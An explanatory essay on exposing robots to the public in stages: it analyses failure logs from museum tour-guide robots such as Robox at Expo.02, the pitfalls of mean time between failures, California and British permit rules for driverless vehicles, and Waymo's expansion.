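# Gradual public exposure of robots as a way to find failures that laboratory testing misses

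## What it means to expose a robot to the public by degrees

Gradual public exposure means putting a robot to work among ordinary people under tight limits, then loosening the limits step by step as experience builds up. Robot museum guides, passenger shuttles, delivery robots and driverless taxis have reached the public in roughly this way. The purpose is partly to get the service running and partly to learn, because people in a museum or on a street do things to a robot that its engineers seldom think to try.

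Robox was a tour-guide robot that a team at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne built for Expo.02, the Swiss national exhibition of 2002. It had a red emergency button that stopped it at once and set off an alarm. When only its builders are present, a robot like this runs until an engineer has a reason to stop it, but visitors to the exhibition pressed the button to see what would happen. They "very frequently tested" it (Siegwart, Arras and colleagues, 2003, *Robox at Expo.02*), and the alarm made it a "popular feature" with some of them (Jensen, Tomatis and colleagues, 2005, *Robots Meet Humans*).

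The button worked as designed, but robots still stopped for reasons its designers never had in mind. An engineer could have pressed it a hundred times in a workshop and confirmed that it stops the robot, without learning anything about how often strangers would want to press it.

### The basic terms

Developers set the conditions in the workshop but not in the exhibition hall. *Controlled testing* is any testing in which the developers set the conditions, such as a run in a laboratory or on a closed track, a simulation, or a staged scenario like one where an engineer steps in front of the robot on cue. A laboratory trial with volunteers also counts, because the developers choose the volunteers and tell them what to do.

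*Exposure* is operation among people and in conditions that the developers do not control. Developers can measure it in hours, distance or encounters. A delivery robot that spends an afternoon on a city sidewalk gains a few hours of exposure and perhaps hundreds of encounters with passers-by, so it matters which figure a developer reports. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, describe public spaces as "largely outside the researcher's control" and add that nobody can fully plan a deployment there.

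Control over a public setting comes in degrees. At Expo.02, staff at the entrance decided how many visitors came in at a time, which no one can do on a public street, but they could not control how visitors behaved. When RHINO, an earlier museum guide, met the public in Bonn, its builders had worked mostly in office-like buildings. *The Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1998) reports that visitors often tried to trick the robot into leaving the area meant for it.

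That area was an early version of what engineers now call an *operational design domain*, the places, speeds, weather and times in which a system is approved to run. The term comes from automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the terms of driving automation. Under that definition, the domain is the set of conditions for which a driving system or feature is specifically designed. It can include limits on weather, geography and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. ASAM, a standards association for the vehicle industry, gives the examples of a slow automated shuttle, whose domain may be fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system, whose domain may be four-lane divided motorways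 in dry conditions only.

The domain in which a robot is allowed to run may differ from the one engineers designed it for, and the public meets the robot only where it is allowed to run. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle must detect when the conditions of its domain no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either alone or by handing control back to a driver. If the developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough inside its domain, they may have to restrict that domain further. Some museum robots ran under very narrow limits. Most of the guide robots in one long-running American series kept to fixed one-way routes.

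Exposing a robot to the public by degrees means exposing it in *stages*. Each stage is a period of exposure under fixed limits, and it ends with a decision to widen the limits, keep them or withdraw the robot. For example, a robot might run on a single route in daylight for three months, after which the operator and the city decide whether it can also run at night.

A *failure* is an event in which the system needs human help or does something it should not. A *critical failure* stops the robot until a person intervenes, as when it loses track of where it is and waits for an attendant. A robot that stops sending pictures to the supervisor's screen but continues its tour has failed, though not critically. The distinction and the example of the pictures come from the team that built Robox. *Designing a Secure and Robust Mobile Interacting Robot for the Long Term*, by Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues,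 defines a failure as any problem that requires human intervention, except presses of the emergency button and cases in which the robot has come too near an object and is blocked.

The exceptions are reasonable for judging the software, but less so for finding out how often a working day goes wrong. The definition also leaves out cases where a robot bumps into a visitor and drives on, because the robot needs nobody's help. Under the wider definition used here, that bump is a failure.

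A *failure mode* is one distinct way of failing, and it may cause many failures. If a robot loses track of its position whenever someone shoves it, and visitors shove it forty times in a month, the log will hold forty failures but only one failure mode. Confusing the two can make forty log entries look like forty separate defects, or one repair look like a fortyfold improvement in engineering.

### Computing a mean time between failures

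The usual summary of a log like this is the *mean time between failures* (MTBF), which is the number of operating hours divided by the number of failures in those hours. For example, if a museum runs 10 robots for 10 hours a day over 20 days, they operate for 2,000 hours in total. If the staff log 400 failures in that time, the MTBF is 2,000 ÷ 400 = 5 hours.

The mean time between failures (MTBF) of 5 hours is for a single robot. With ten robots running, one fails somewhere in the hall every half hour on average, and the staff see 20 failures a day. If only 100 of the 400 failures were critical, the mean time between critical failures is 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 hours. Both the 5-hour and 20-hour figures are correct for the same robots over the same weeks, so an MTBF means little unless the reader knows which failures it counts.

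It also depends on when they started counting. Suppose most of the trouble came early:

| Period | Operating hours | Failures | MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 5 | 500 | 250 | 2 hours |
| Days 6 to 20 | 1,500 | 150 | 10 hours |
| All 20 days | 2,000 | 400 | 5 hours |

The overall mean time between failures (MTBF) of 5 hours overstates the robots' reliability in the opening days and understates it in the last two weeks. Someone could report 10 hours from the same accurate log by leaving out the first five days. Published MTBFs for Expo.02 also differ widely. Siegwart and colleagues leave out the first four weeks, whereas Jensen and colleagues average over the whole exhibition.

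Engineers use *reliability growth* to mean a fall in the failure rate that comes from finding and repairing faults. The table is consistent with reliability growth, but the rate could also have fallen because visitors grew bored of shoving the robots, or because attendants learned to steer a robot out of trouble before it needed rescuing. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the repair records with the log.

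The larger weakness of the MTBF is that it counts every failure equally. Another invented log also covers 2,000 hours and 400 failures. In 399 of them the speech program froze, and in the other a robot with a blind sensor drove into a child. If the engineers repair only the sensor, the MTBF rises from 5 hours to about 5.01 (2,000 ÷ 399). If they repair only the speech program, it rises to 2,000 hours, even though the robot is as dangerous as before.

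### How public trials began

Trials among the public began in museums and were short. RHINO worked for six days in mid-1997 in a densely crowded museum (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999, *Experiences with an Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot*), and its successor Minerva spent two weeks of 1998 in a Smithsonian museum (Thrun, Bennewitz and colleagues, 1999, *MINERVA*). Longer installations followed. Arras and Burgard (2002), in *Robots in Exhibitions*, sorted the projects by duration: several days (RHINO), several weeks (Minerva), several months (Expo.02) and several years, the last group including a series of robots in natural science museums and three in Berlin's Museum of Communication. In the 2010s small automated shuttles began carrying passengers on short fixed routes in a number of cities, usually slowly and with an attendant aboard. In 2020 Waymo, the self-driving company that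 grew out of Google, opened driverless taxi rides to the general public around Phoenix, Arizona, and robotaxi companies have since had to issue recalls for software faults. Over roughly two decades the machines went from walking pace to the speed of city traffic, and their developers lost most of their control over who came near them.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Supporters of public exposure may be making any of three claims. The weak claim is that exposure finds failures that controlled testing missed. The middle claim is that finding them this way is worth the harm and expense, compared with what better testing would have required and caught. The strong claim is that accumulated exposure shows the system to be safe.

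The weak claim needs the least evidence. To establish it for a particular failure, it is enough to show that the failure occurred in public and that recorded tests had not found it. But tests can miss a failure either because engineers ran a sensible test and saw nothing or because they never ran the test. At Expo.02 the robots met the public after only two days of on-site testing, because the organisers did not grant the team the longer period it had asked for. Siegwart and colleagues say that the software was still in its test phase when the doors opened. More days of testing in an empty hall would probably have uncovered some of the failures that the first visitors exposed. The middle claim concerns whether public exposure was needed to find a failure.

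Anyone who defends the middle claim has to weigh the harms and burdens of exposure against those of further testing. Exposure can injure, frighten or annoy people and block streets, and it requires staff to attend to the robot. Further testing involves track time, simulations and delay. The comparison also requires an estimate of which failures the extra testing would have caught, which is hard to make because nobody ran those tests. Poor documentation of testing practice makes it harder still. Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger (2022), who followed a service robot from laboratory experiments into operation, remark that surprisingly little is known about how developers of such robots test them.

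The consequences of failing in public also vary a great deal with the setting. Arras and Burgard observe that exhibitions are forgiving, since poor performance may pass unnoticed and a breakdown can even become part of the show. Public roads are much less forgiving. Someone could therefore consistently accept the middle claim for museum guides and reject it for taxis.

The strong claim is about hours the robot has not yet run, while the other two are about events that have already happened. Evidence that exposure is good at finding failures therefore does not establish the strong claim. A proofreader who finds thirty misprints on a first pass has shown that proofreading works, but if anything we should then expect the text to contain more misprints. Similarly, a trial that finds thirty failure modes strongly supports the weak claim but, at the time of discovery, counts against the strong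 one. Repairing those thirty does not show how many others remain.

A long record in which very little goes wrong would support the strong claim but not the weak one. Such a record is also hard to interpret. The robot may be safe, the stage may have been too easy (quiet streets and good weather), or the dangerous failure mode may be rare. A failure that appears about once in 100,000 hours will most likely not appear in a 2,000-hour trial.

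The robot also changes during the trial. Engineers repair it as they go, so the hours before a repair belong to a somewhat different machine, and a repair can introduce a fault in something that used to work (a *regression*). Widening the domain has a similar effect, because a thousand uneventful hours by day are weak evidence about nights. The two uses of exposure therefore conflict. To find failures, a developer should repair quickly and keep moving into harder conditions, but to build a safety record, the developer should freeze the software and the domain while the hours accumulate, which may mean leaving known faults in place until the count ends.

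Defenders of the strong claim can fairly argue that if failures become less frequent after repairs, while conditions stay equally hard, the trend is evidence that the system is getting safer from common failures, which dominate the trend. But a claim of safety is mostly about rare, severe failures, which barely affect the trend. One such sensor fault moved a system's mean time between failures from 5 hours to only 5.01.

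## How exposure is raised in stages, and who decides

An operator can widen a robot's exposure along at least six dimensions: human supervision, place, hours and weather, speed, the number of machines, and the people who may ride in them or meet them. Widening each one brings different problems, and some of these changes are much easier to reverse than others.

### What an operator can widen

Removing the human supervisor changes more than it seems to, because much of the supervisor's work is never logged. A safety driver, the trained employee behind the wheel of a self-driving car, brakes when the car hesitates, closes a door that a passenger left open and talks to the police officer at the window. Without the driver, the car must operate alone or with *remote assistance*, which is advice from a person somewhere else. The operator can put the driver back at the cost of wages, but only if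 the vehicle still has a steering wheel, and some companies build robotaxis without one.

A new place exposes the robot to road layouts, signs and local habits it has not encountered. This is the easiest kind of expansion to undo, since the operator can redraw the boundary on a map and send it to every vehicle. A new type of road also counts as a new place. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, but service on city streets continued, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

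Night service exposes cars to darkness, drunk passengers and emptier, faster roads, and an operator can reverse it just by changing the timetable. Exposure to bad weather is harder to control. An operator can keep its fleet off the road when the forecast is bad, as Waymo did in effect when it paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets. But if rain starts mid-trip, the car has to recognise it on its own and find somewhere safe to stop.

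Higher speed leaves less time to react and makes a crash worse. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so it is about twice as high at 35 miles per hour as at 25 (35² ÷ 25² = 1.96). An operator can lower the car's maximum speed with a software update, although a car moving slowly on a fast road is also a hazard.

Adding machines to a fleet creates a risk that many will fail at once from a shared cause, even though each new one does only what the earlier ones did. If one robotaxi stalls in a power cut, a remote assistant can help it, but if several hundred stall in the same ten minutes, they block streets while they wait for the same few assistants. Robotaxis did shut down in San Francisco during a power outage. The operator can shrink a fleet by parking some of it.

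Companies usually let employees ride first, then invited volunteers, then anyone. Outside riders do things that employees avoid, such as falling asleep in the car. An operator can restrict the service to approved riders again overnight, but it can change which pedestrians and cyclists the car meets only by changing where and when it runs.

### Why one change at a time

Suppose a company runs delivery robots that stop and need rescuing at the following rates. The figures are invented.

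| Stops per 100 hours | Attendant walking alongside | No attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 2 |
| Night | 1 | 6 |

If the company starts night deliveries and withdraws the attendants in the same week, the rate rises from 1 to 6 and either change could be the cause. Its engineers might spend a month on the night cameras. If it instead adds night deliveries while the attendants are still there, the rate stays at 1 and rises to 6 only when they leave. The engineers then know to ask what the attendants were doing at night, and may learn that they were nudging the robots around unlit rubbish bins. Darkness alone adds nothing and removing the attendants alone adds one stop, but the two changes together add five.

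The company could fill in the table faster by splitting its robots into four groups, one for each cell, and running them all in the same weeks. This would also show the interaction directly. But some robots would go straight to night work without an attendant, which is the step that stages are meant to delay, so this approach suits a slow food-delivery robot better than a car.

A stage planned around one change can end up with two if the season changes, a school term begins, or the developer installs new software partway through.

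### California's permit stages

In the United States the states largely decide whether a driverless vehicle may use their roads. Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply for *deployment*, which means operation outside the testing programme. Ariel Wolf, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, called this "crawl, walk, run" in FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* and contrasted it with the less prescriptive approach of at least 26 other states.

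California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for the testing stages requires a company to test its vehicles in controlled conditions that simulate each intended operational design domain as closely as practicable before testing them on public roads. The company itself judges whether the results are good enough.

For the first public stage, the company then needs five million dollars of cover for injury and damage, trained test drivers, and a description of its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The company may carry members of the public during testing but may not charge them.

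Before removing the driver, the company must have driven a minimum number of miles in autonomous mode across the whole domain with a driver aboard. It must also submit a year of reports on collisions, hard braking and system failures, show that the vehicle has a working link to remote staff, and publish a plan that tells firefighters and police how to deal with an empty car. Since July 2026, remote staff for lighter vehicles must answer an emergency call within 30 seconds.

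Deployment without a driver requires a second helping of miles, this time driverless. The thresholds are as follows.

| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver, before driverless testing | Driverless miles, before driverless deployment | Miles for a later widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed (top speed of 20 to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy truck (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

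The final text keeps the 2025 draft's requirement of 500,000 truck miles in each of two testing phases, so a driverless truck needs a million test miles before it can go into service. Up to 400,000 miles in each phase may come from other states, provided the company reports them as California requires and the conditions there are the same or comparable. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the changes to the draft, defines "comparable" by road type, speed, lane use, climate, signs and markings. The out-of-state allowance matters to truck developers, several of which have been testing in Texas because California did not let them test at home.

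Aurora and Kodiak received the first two truck permits in August 2026 (Dnistran, *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*). Both are at the first stage, with a safety driver aboard. Days before the permits were issued, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

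The table lists only miles because the rules set no maximum number of failures. A company could have two system failures or two hundred over its 50,000 miles (roughly what an average American drives in four years) and still meet the threshold. The miles must also be spread "throughout" the domain, but the rules do not say how evenly, so a company could drive most of them on its quietest streets. The DMV then approves the application if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk".

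The DMV has also changed what companies must report. They used to report every *disengagement*, or switch from automated to manual control, and the industry objected that many of these were routine. The department agreed that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report cases in which the driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. This removes a lot of noise and stops penalising cautious drivers. But when a test driver takes over because a system with no malfunction has misread a roadworks sign, the company may no longer have to report it, and such misreadings are a large part of what public exposure is good at finding. Reports of hard braking and collisions will include only some of them.

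### What needs permission after deployment

A testing permit lasts two years. A deployment permit lasts until the company gives it up or the DMV suspends or revokes it, so the last stage has no scheduled decision. Instead, the company needs new approval for certain changes. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment lists seven: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour above the permitted one, a new area, the removal of a restricted condition such as heavy rain, a new vehicle model, and different days or hours. The company must support the change with an updated safety case and the miles in the table's last column.

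Most of the six dimensions are on that list, though the speed rule is loose. A company with a 35 mph permit could go to 50 without approval, which doubles the energy of a crash. Fleet size is not on the list. A company may mention its expected fleet size in its safety case, and it must tell local authorities how many vehicles it will use for driverless testing, but it does not need approval to go from 300 deployed cars to 3,000. The DMV can only act afterwards, by ordering the company to reduce its fleet.

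That power is one of a set of targeted restrictions. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The department can also shorten hours or require a driver in the car again. It normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending or restricting a deployment permit, but it can act at once if there is an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. A regulator that could only impose a full suspension might hesitate over a moderate problem, so the smaller penalties probably make it more willing to act.

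Who may ride depends on both the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers and has separate requirements for robotaxis. The 2026 rules left those requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

### How Britain divides the decision

Companies can already hold trials on British roads without a special permit, as long as the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator, who may be outside it, is ready to take control. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation for the vehicle, a licence for the operator of vehicles that have no responsible person aboard, and a permit for passenger services.

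To gain authorisation, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally in stated places and circumstances. The Act requires the government to write principles for judging what counts as "safely", and these must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act sets no mileage threshold and leaves later regulations and the assessors to decide what evidence is needed. California, by contrast, sets in advance how much a company must drive but not how well. In 2025 the British government said it planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027, with passenger pilots from spring 2026.

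Local authorities also differ in their power to refuse a service. In California, the company sends them written notice of where and when it will operate. Under the British Act, a driverless service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local body that licenses taxis.

### Sending new software to part of a fleet

California's list of seven changes does not include new software, although it may alter a vehicle's behaviour more than a new district would. The DMV had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. It dropped the proposal after commenters said that "material" was unclear and that the paperwork would be heavy. The company therefore decides how to introduce a new version on the road.

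The usual precaution is a *staged update*. Engineers test the new version in simulation and with safety drivers, then install it on a small part of the driverless fleet while the rest keep the old one. If both groups drive the same streets in the same weeks, engineers can compare the two versions fairly, because weather or a street festival affects both groups.

In an invented example, each car in a fleet of 1,000 runs 12 hours a day. With the old software version, a car gets stuck about once every 1,000 hours of driving, but a regression in the new version triples that rate. If 50 cars get the new version, they run 6,000 hours in ten days and get stuck about 18 times, compared with about 6 on the old version. Engineers notice and restore the old version, by which time the regression has caused about 12 extra incidents. If all 1,000 cars had received the new version, it would have caused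 about 240 extra incidents in the same ten days.

The method works less well for rare faults, which 6,000 hours will probably miss and which will then reach the whole fleet. Reverting to the old version also brings back whatever faults the new one fixed. When an update fixes a dangerous defect, limiting it to 50 cars leaves 950 on the road with the defect, and the operator may do better to park them. California gives manufacturers less discretion over vehicles that private owners will one day buy, because they must keep the automated system off public roads until the owner has installed the available safety updates.

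### Waymo on city streets

Waymo raised exposure along one dimension at a time, and later along several at once. In April 2017 it invited volunteers in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, to ride free with a safety driver at the wheel, which widened the group of riders. That November it began running some cars there with nobody in the driver's seat. In December 2018 it started charging for rides, mostly still with safety drivers, and in October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the general public. Arizona asked for a written statement that driverless vehicles met its legal requirements but not for a mileage record, so Waymo itself set nearly all of the conditions for moving to each new stage.

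Waymo then repeated much of the sequence in San Francisco, where regulators had to approve more of the steps. In August 2021 it began carrying invited riders, with safety drivers in the cars. In November 2022 the Public Utilities Commission let Waymo carry the public without a driver, free of charge. In August 2023 the commission allowed fares for driverless rides across the city at any hour, over the objections of city officials. Waymo dropped its waiting list there in June 2024. It opened its service to everyone in Los Angeles in November 2024, followed by Austin in March 2025 and Atlanta that June.

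On 21 November 2025 the DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and roughly the city of Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo did not say when it would use the new territory, and San Diego still needed the commission's approval, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The permit set an upper limit on where Waymo could operate. Nine months later, in August 2026, the company expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

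Waymo expanded faster elsewhere, from driverless rides in five cities in November 2025 to 15 metropolitan areas a year later, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The newer areas include Las Vegas, Dallas and Denver, all limited to city streets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Recalls of about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and nearly 3,900 in June 2026 give a rough idea of how the fleet grew.

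Waymo took three and a half years in Phoenix to go from the first invited riders to driverless rides for everyone, and almost three in San Francisco. It then added ten more metropolitan areas in one year. The faster pace is plausibly justified for things common to most cities, such as traffic lights and lane changes, because the system has already met them. The case is weaker for conditions peculiar to one city. Adding cities, cars and software versions in the same months also makes it harder to tell which of them caused a fault that appears in one city.

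### What a good gate needs

Deciding whether to widen a robot's public exposure is useful only if the answer can be no, which requires a criterion set in advance. The Robox team at Expo.02 did not really have one, because the exhibition's opening date determined when the robots met the public. California's mileage thresholds are better than a date, since they at least guarantee some experience. But they measure only the amount of testing, so a fuller criterion would also name events that stop a widening regardless of mileage, such as a second failure of a kind that the company has reported as repaired.

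Public exposure is meant to find failures nobody thought of, so a list of criteria written beforehand cannot include them. A company that only has to pass the list will also optimize for it. This is a good reason to give a regulator discretion in addition to the fixed criterion. Discretion alone does not help much, because after a year of investment and with a launch planned, people who want to proceed can judge almost any record reasonable.

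Someone outside the company therefore has to be able to refuse the next stage, because even an operator with excellent safety staff earns nothing by prolonging the current one. The DMV can refuse, restrict or revoke permission, and it can bring in outside experts to review a safety case. However, it reviews only a description of the safety case, because it chose not to require all the underlying evidence. Most of its data also comes from the company, although submitting misleading data is a ground for suspension. Police officers can now send the DMV notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which gives it a source that the company does not control.

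Finally, operators need a way to reduce exposure and to raise it again afterwards. They should rehearse withdrawal before they need it, checking that the fleet can leave a district within minutes, that they still employ enough safety drivers, and that the old software still runs. California tests the first of these in practice by requiring companies to direct their fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. The rules for restoring exposure are less developed. A company with light vehicles needs 25,000 test miles to open a new type of road, but the rules set no minimum mileage for reopening one that the DMV has closed, even though the company has already failed there. The company submits data on how it has addressed the problem, and the department lifts the restriction once it is satisfied.

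## What tour-guide robots revealed over months among visitors

The Robox robots opened to the full public on 15 May 2002, after two days of testing in the hall and with no smaller stage in between. Jensen and colleagues describe the first 30 days as a trial phase, but thousands of people were already visiting each day. The five-month log therefore mixes faults in an unfinished machine, which a laboratory could have found, with problems that only a crowd could reveal. The team recorded the failures in enough detail to separate the two fairly well.

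### Robox at Expo.02

The exhibition hall in Neuchâtel covered about 315 square metres and held around 125 visitors at a time. Between six and eleven robots worked there every day for 159 days. Each stood 1.65 metres tall, weighed 115 kilograms and led visitors from exhibit to exhibit, talking in one of four languages. By 20 October the robots had run for 13,313 hours and travelled 3,316 kilometres among 686,405 visitors. They averaged about 10 centimetres a second when moving and had a top speed of 60 centimetres a second.

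Tomatis and colleagues count 4,378 failures over the five months, of which 4,086 were critical. That is one critical failure every 3.26 hours of robot operation, or about 26 a day for the staff looking after the hall. The count excludes button presses and blocked robots, so the staff had more to deal with than that.

### Two computers and a safety processor

The team divided the software between two computers according to how much harm a fault could do. Everything that could move the robot ran on the navigation computer, including the programs for the laser scanners, bumpers, motors, obstacle avoidance and *localisation* (calculating where the robot is). Its operating system, XO/2, gives each urgent task a fixed deadline and stops the robot in a controlled way if a task misses it. The interaction computer, an industrial PC running Windows 2000, handled speech, the mechanical face, the four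 coloured buttons and the script of the tour. The team could buy speech software for Windows, and a fault that silenced the robot during a tour would not endanger anyone.

A program on the navigation computer, called the security controller, monitored speed control, obstacle avoidance, and the drivers for the scanners and bumpers. If one of these tasks crashed, the security controller restarted it. If the restart failed, it stopped the robot, switched on a warning light and emailed the maintenance staff.

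A third, much simpler processor worked independently of both computers. It stopped the robot if the security controller's regular signal went missing for 200 milliseconds, if the navigation computer failed to acknowledge a bumper contact, or if the robot went faster than 0.6 metres a second. In each case it short-circuited the motors to stop the robot, and it sounded an alarm.

The critical failures break down as follows.

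| Source | Critical failures | Share | Operating hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction computer | 3,216 | 79% | 4.1 |
| Navigation computer, robot lost | 504 | 12% | 26.4 |
| Navigation computer, software faults | 190 | 5% | 70.1 |
| Hardware | 176 | 4% | 75.6 |
| All | 4,086 | 100% | 3.3 |

(Another of the team's accounts gives 98 hardware failures. Only 176 makes the parts add up to 4,086.)

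The division worked as intended, since nearly four-fifths of the critical failures came from the interaction computer, which could not drive the robot into anyone. Staff could often fix these by double-clicking to restart a program. The navigation software was much more reliable, for several possible reasons. The laboratory had five years of experience with navigation, whereas the interaction software was new and reached its final version only on 1 July, almost seven weeks after the opening. The navigation team also wrote in Oberon-2, whose compiler rejects many faulty programs before they can run. Most of the interaction faults were memory errors, which this kind of language largely prevents. The log cannot show how much experience, time and language each contributed to the difference.

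### How quickly the robots improved

In the first three weeks, the mean time between critical failures was 1.41 hours. The main cause was the program that ran the tour script, which mishandled its list of running tasks. The team repaired it while visitors were in the hall, and the mean time between critical failures roughly tripled.

Published accounts disagree about the average time between failures from week four to the end. Tomatis and colleagues give 4.61 hours, while another account from the team gives 4.02. The totals show that the second figure is correct. The robots ran for 1,686 hours in the first three weeks, which at 1.41 hours per failure means about 1,196 failures. That leaves 2,890 failures in the remaining 11,627 hours, or one every 4.02 hours. A figure of 4.61 hours would leave about 370 of the recorded failures unaccounted for.

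Siegwart and colleagues give 8.6 hours between failures for the period after the first four weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the same totals, because about 1,600 failures would then have had to occur in the fourth week alone, more than two for every hour a robot ran. The 8.6 hours may be based on a narrower class of failure.

The team hardly needed visitors to discover a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 1.41 hours. At that rate, one robot running in a locked room for a 48-hour weekend would have failed about 34 times. The true number would have been lower, because visitors pressing buttons must have triggered some of the crashes, but the weekend would still have exposed the worst of the instability. This would have been a *soak test*, in which engineers leave a system running for a long time to see what breaks.

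Jensen and colleagues plot the robots' mean time between failures day by day. It rose from 1 hour to 7 over the first 30 days and dropped again in the last month, which a growth curve fitted to the first month would not have predicted. By then the exhibition had extended its opening time from about 10 hours a day to 12, and the team had designed the robots for 10. The longer day wore out both the batteries and the staff, who did not always stop visitors from kicking the robots or pushing them around.

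### The frozen laser scan

Each robot had two laser scanners that swept the hall at about knee height. Ten times a second, the obstacle avoidance program used the latest scan to choose a speed and direction that would still let the robot stop in time.

In the fifth week, heat in the hall made scanners fail. When one did, the obstacle avoidance program kept receiving the scanner's last scan. If that scan showed two metres of clear floor, the program's data still showed two clear metres ahead as the robot moved forward. The program worked correctly, but on old data, so it drove the robot into the next thing in its way.

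The safeguards covered crashed tasks, missed deadlines, excessive speed and unacknowledged bumper contacts, but a stale scan might not cause any of these before the collision. The team then had the security controller supervise the scanner data as well.

Heat in the hall, which the developers had not planned for, triggered the failure, but the defect behind it was ordinary. An engineer could have found it in a few minutes by unplugging a scanner while a robot drove across the workshop. Many other faults, such as a loose cable, can interrupt a scanner, and the robot would have reacted the same way to any of them.

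Jensen and colleagues write that no accidents occurred at Expo.02, while Siegwart and colleagues acknowledge collisions but say that visitors typically provoked them. The frozen scan caused at least one unprovoked collision, so the claim of no accidents holds only if "accident" means harm to a person. The consequences were mild because the robot was slow. At top speed it had about 21 joules of kinetic energy, roughly that of a two-kilogram bag dropped from one metre, and its foam bumpers stopped it on contact.

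### How 504 robots lost their way

A Robox estimated its position by counting the turns of its wheels, then corrected the estimate by matching straight edges in the laser scan, such as walls, to a map. Older versions of this method followed a single estimate and could not recover if it was wrong. The new version kept several candidate positions at once. Siegwart, Arras and colleagues write in *Design, Implementation and Exploitation of a New Fully Autonomous Tour Guide Robot* that a robot using it "cannot get lost anymore".

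In the hall, robots got lost 504 times, about three times a day. This usually began with a traffic jam, when visitors crowded around the robots or two robots met head-on and neither could move. The scanners on all the robots were at the same height, so the robots had trouble detecting one another. The team had fitted reflectors to help, but the software drew an outline around each reflector that was larger than the real robot. Two robots with room to pass could therefore each calculate that they were already touching, so neither moved.

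Staff would then push or turn one of the robots to clear the jam. A switch disconnected the motors so that a person could roll the robot freely, but many people did not use it. Pushing a robot with its motors connected threw off the count of wheel turns so badly that the localisation program could not recover. Visitors saw the staff pushing robots and began to push them too. Siegwart and colleagues rank the staff as the most frequent cause of these failures and the visitors who copied them as the second.

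The program quite often found the robot's position again at once, even in a crowd, so the 504 cases are those in which a person had to help. Tomatis and colleagues argue that these are not software failures because the pushing violated the assumptions behind the localisation method. The navigation software has a mean time between failures of 70.1 hours without these cases, while the navigation computer has one of 19.2 hours with them. The lower figure is the one that matters to whoever runs the hall. Exposure to visitors showed that it was wrong to assume people would use the switch.

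Roboticists have long called it "kidnapping" when somebody moves a robot without its sensors registering the move. Dragging a Robox across a workshop floor could have shown that a robot gets lost when this happens, but not that helpful employees would do it several times a day or that visitors would do it for fun.

### Visitors and the script

Some of the problems came from how the robots greeted visitors. One version of the greeting assigned a colour to each language so that visitors could choose by pressing a coloured button. When they heard "red for French", some visitors immediately pressed the red emergency button instead. Two robots could recognise speech and asked, in each language in turn, whether the visitor spoke it. The robots were set up to recognise "yes" or "no", but some visitors gave answers such as "Ich spreche Deutsch". Others answered before the robot had finished the question,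 when it could not yet process a reply, or hesitated until it had stopped waiting for one. The team rewrote the greeting several times and moved the waiting robots into a hallway, where visitors had fewer distractions.

The team also programmed the robots to complain when somebody blocked their way. Visitors enjoyed this, and blocking a robot became a popular game. When the team tried to fix the problem by writing more varied complaints, visitors blocked the robots more persistently, which made it harder to keep the tours on schedule.

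Before the opening, the team tested the robot's facial expressions on 37 people. They recognised fear, sorrow and joy easily but had trouble with disgust, anger and surprise, so the team added symbols to the display in the robot's eye, such as a question mark for surprise. This test worked because the team already knew what it wanted to find out. "Red for French" would probably have come up just as quickly if a few dozen people had tried to choose a language without help, whereas the blocking game developed because there was an audience and a steady supply of newcomers.

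### RHINO and Minerva

The two earlier museum guides ran for far less time, so failures had less opportunity to appear. RHINO covered 19 kilometres in six days and Minerva 44 kilometres in two weeks. Both relied on computers elsewhere in the building for localisation and so needed a working radio link, whereas a Robox carried everything it needed on board. Minerva was much faster, reaching 1.63 metres a second.

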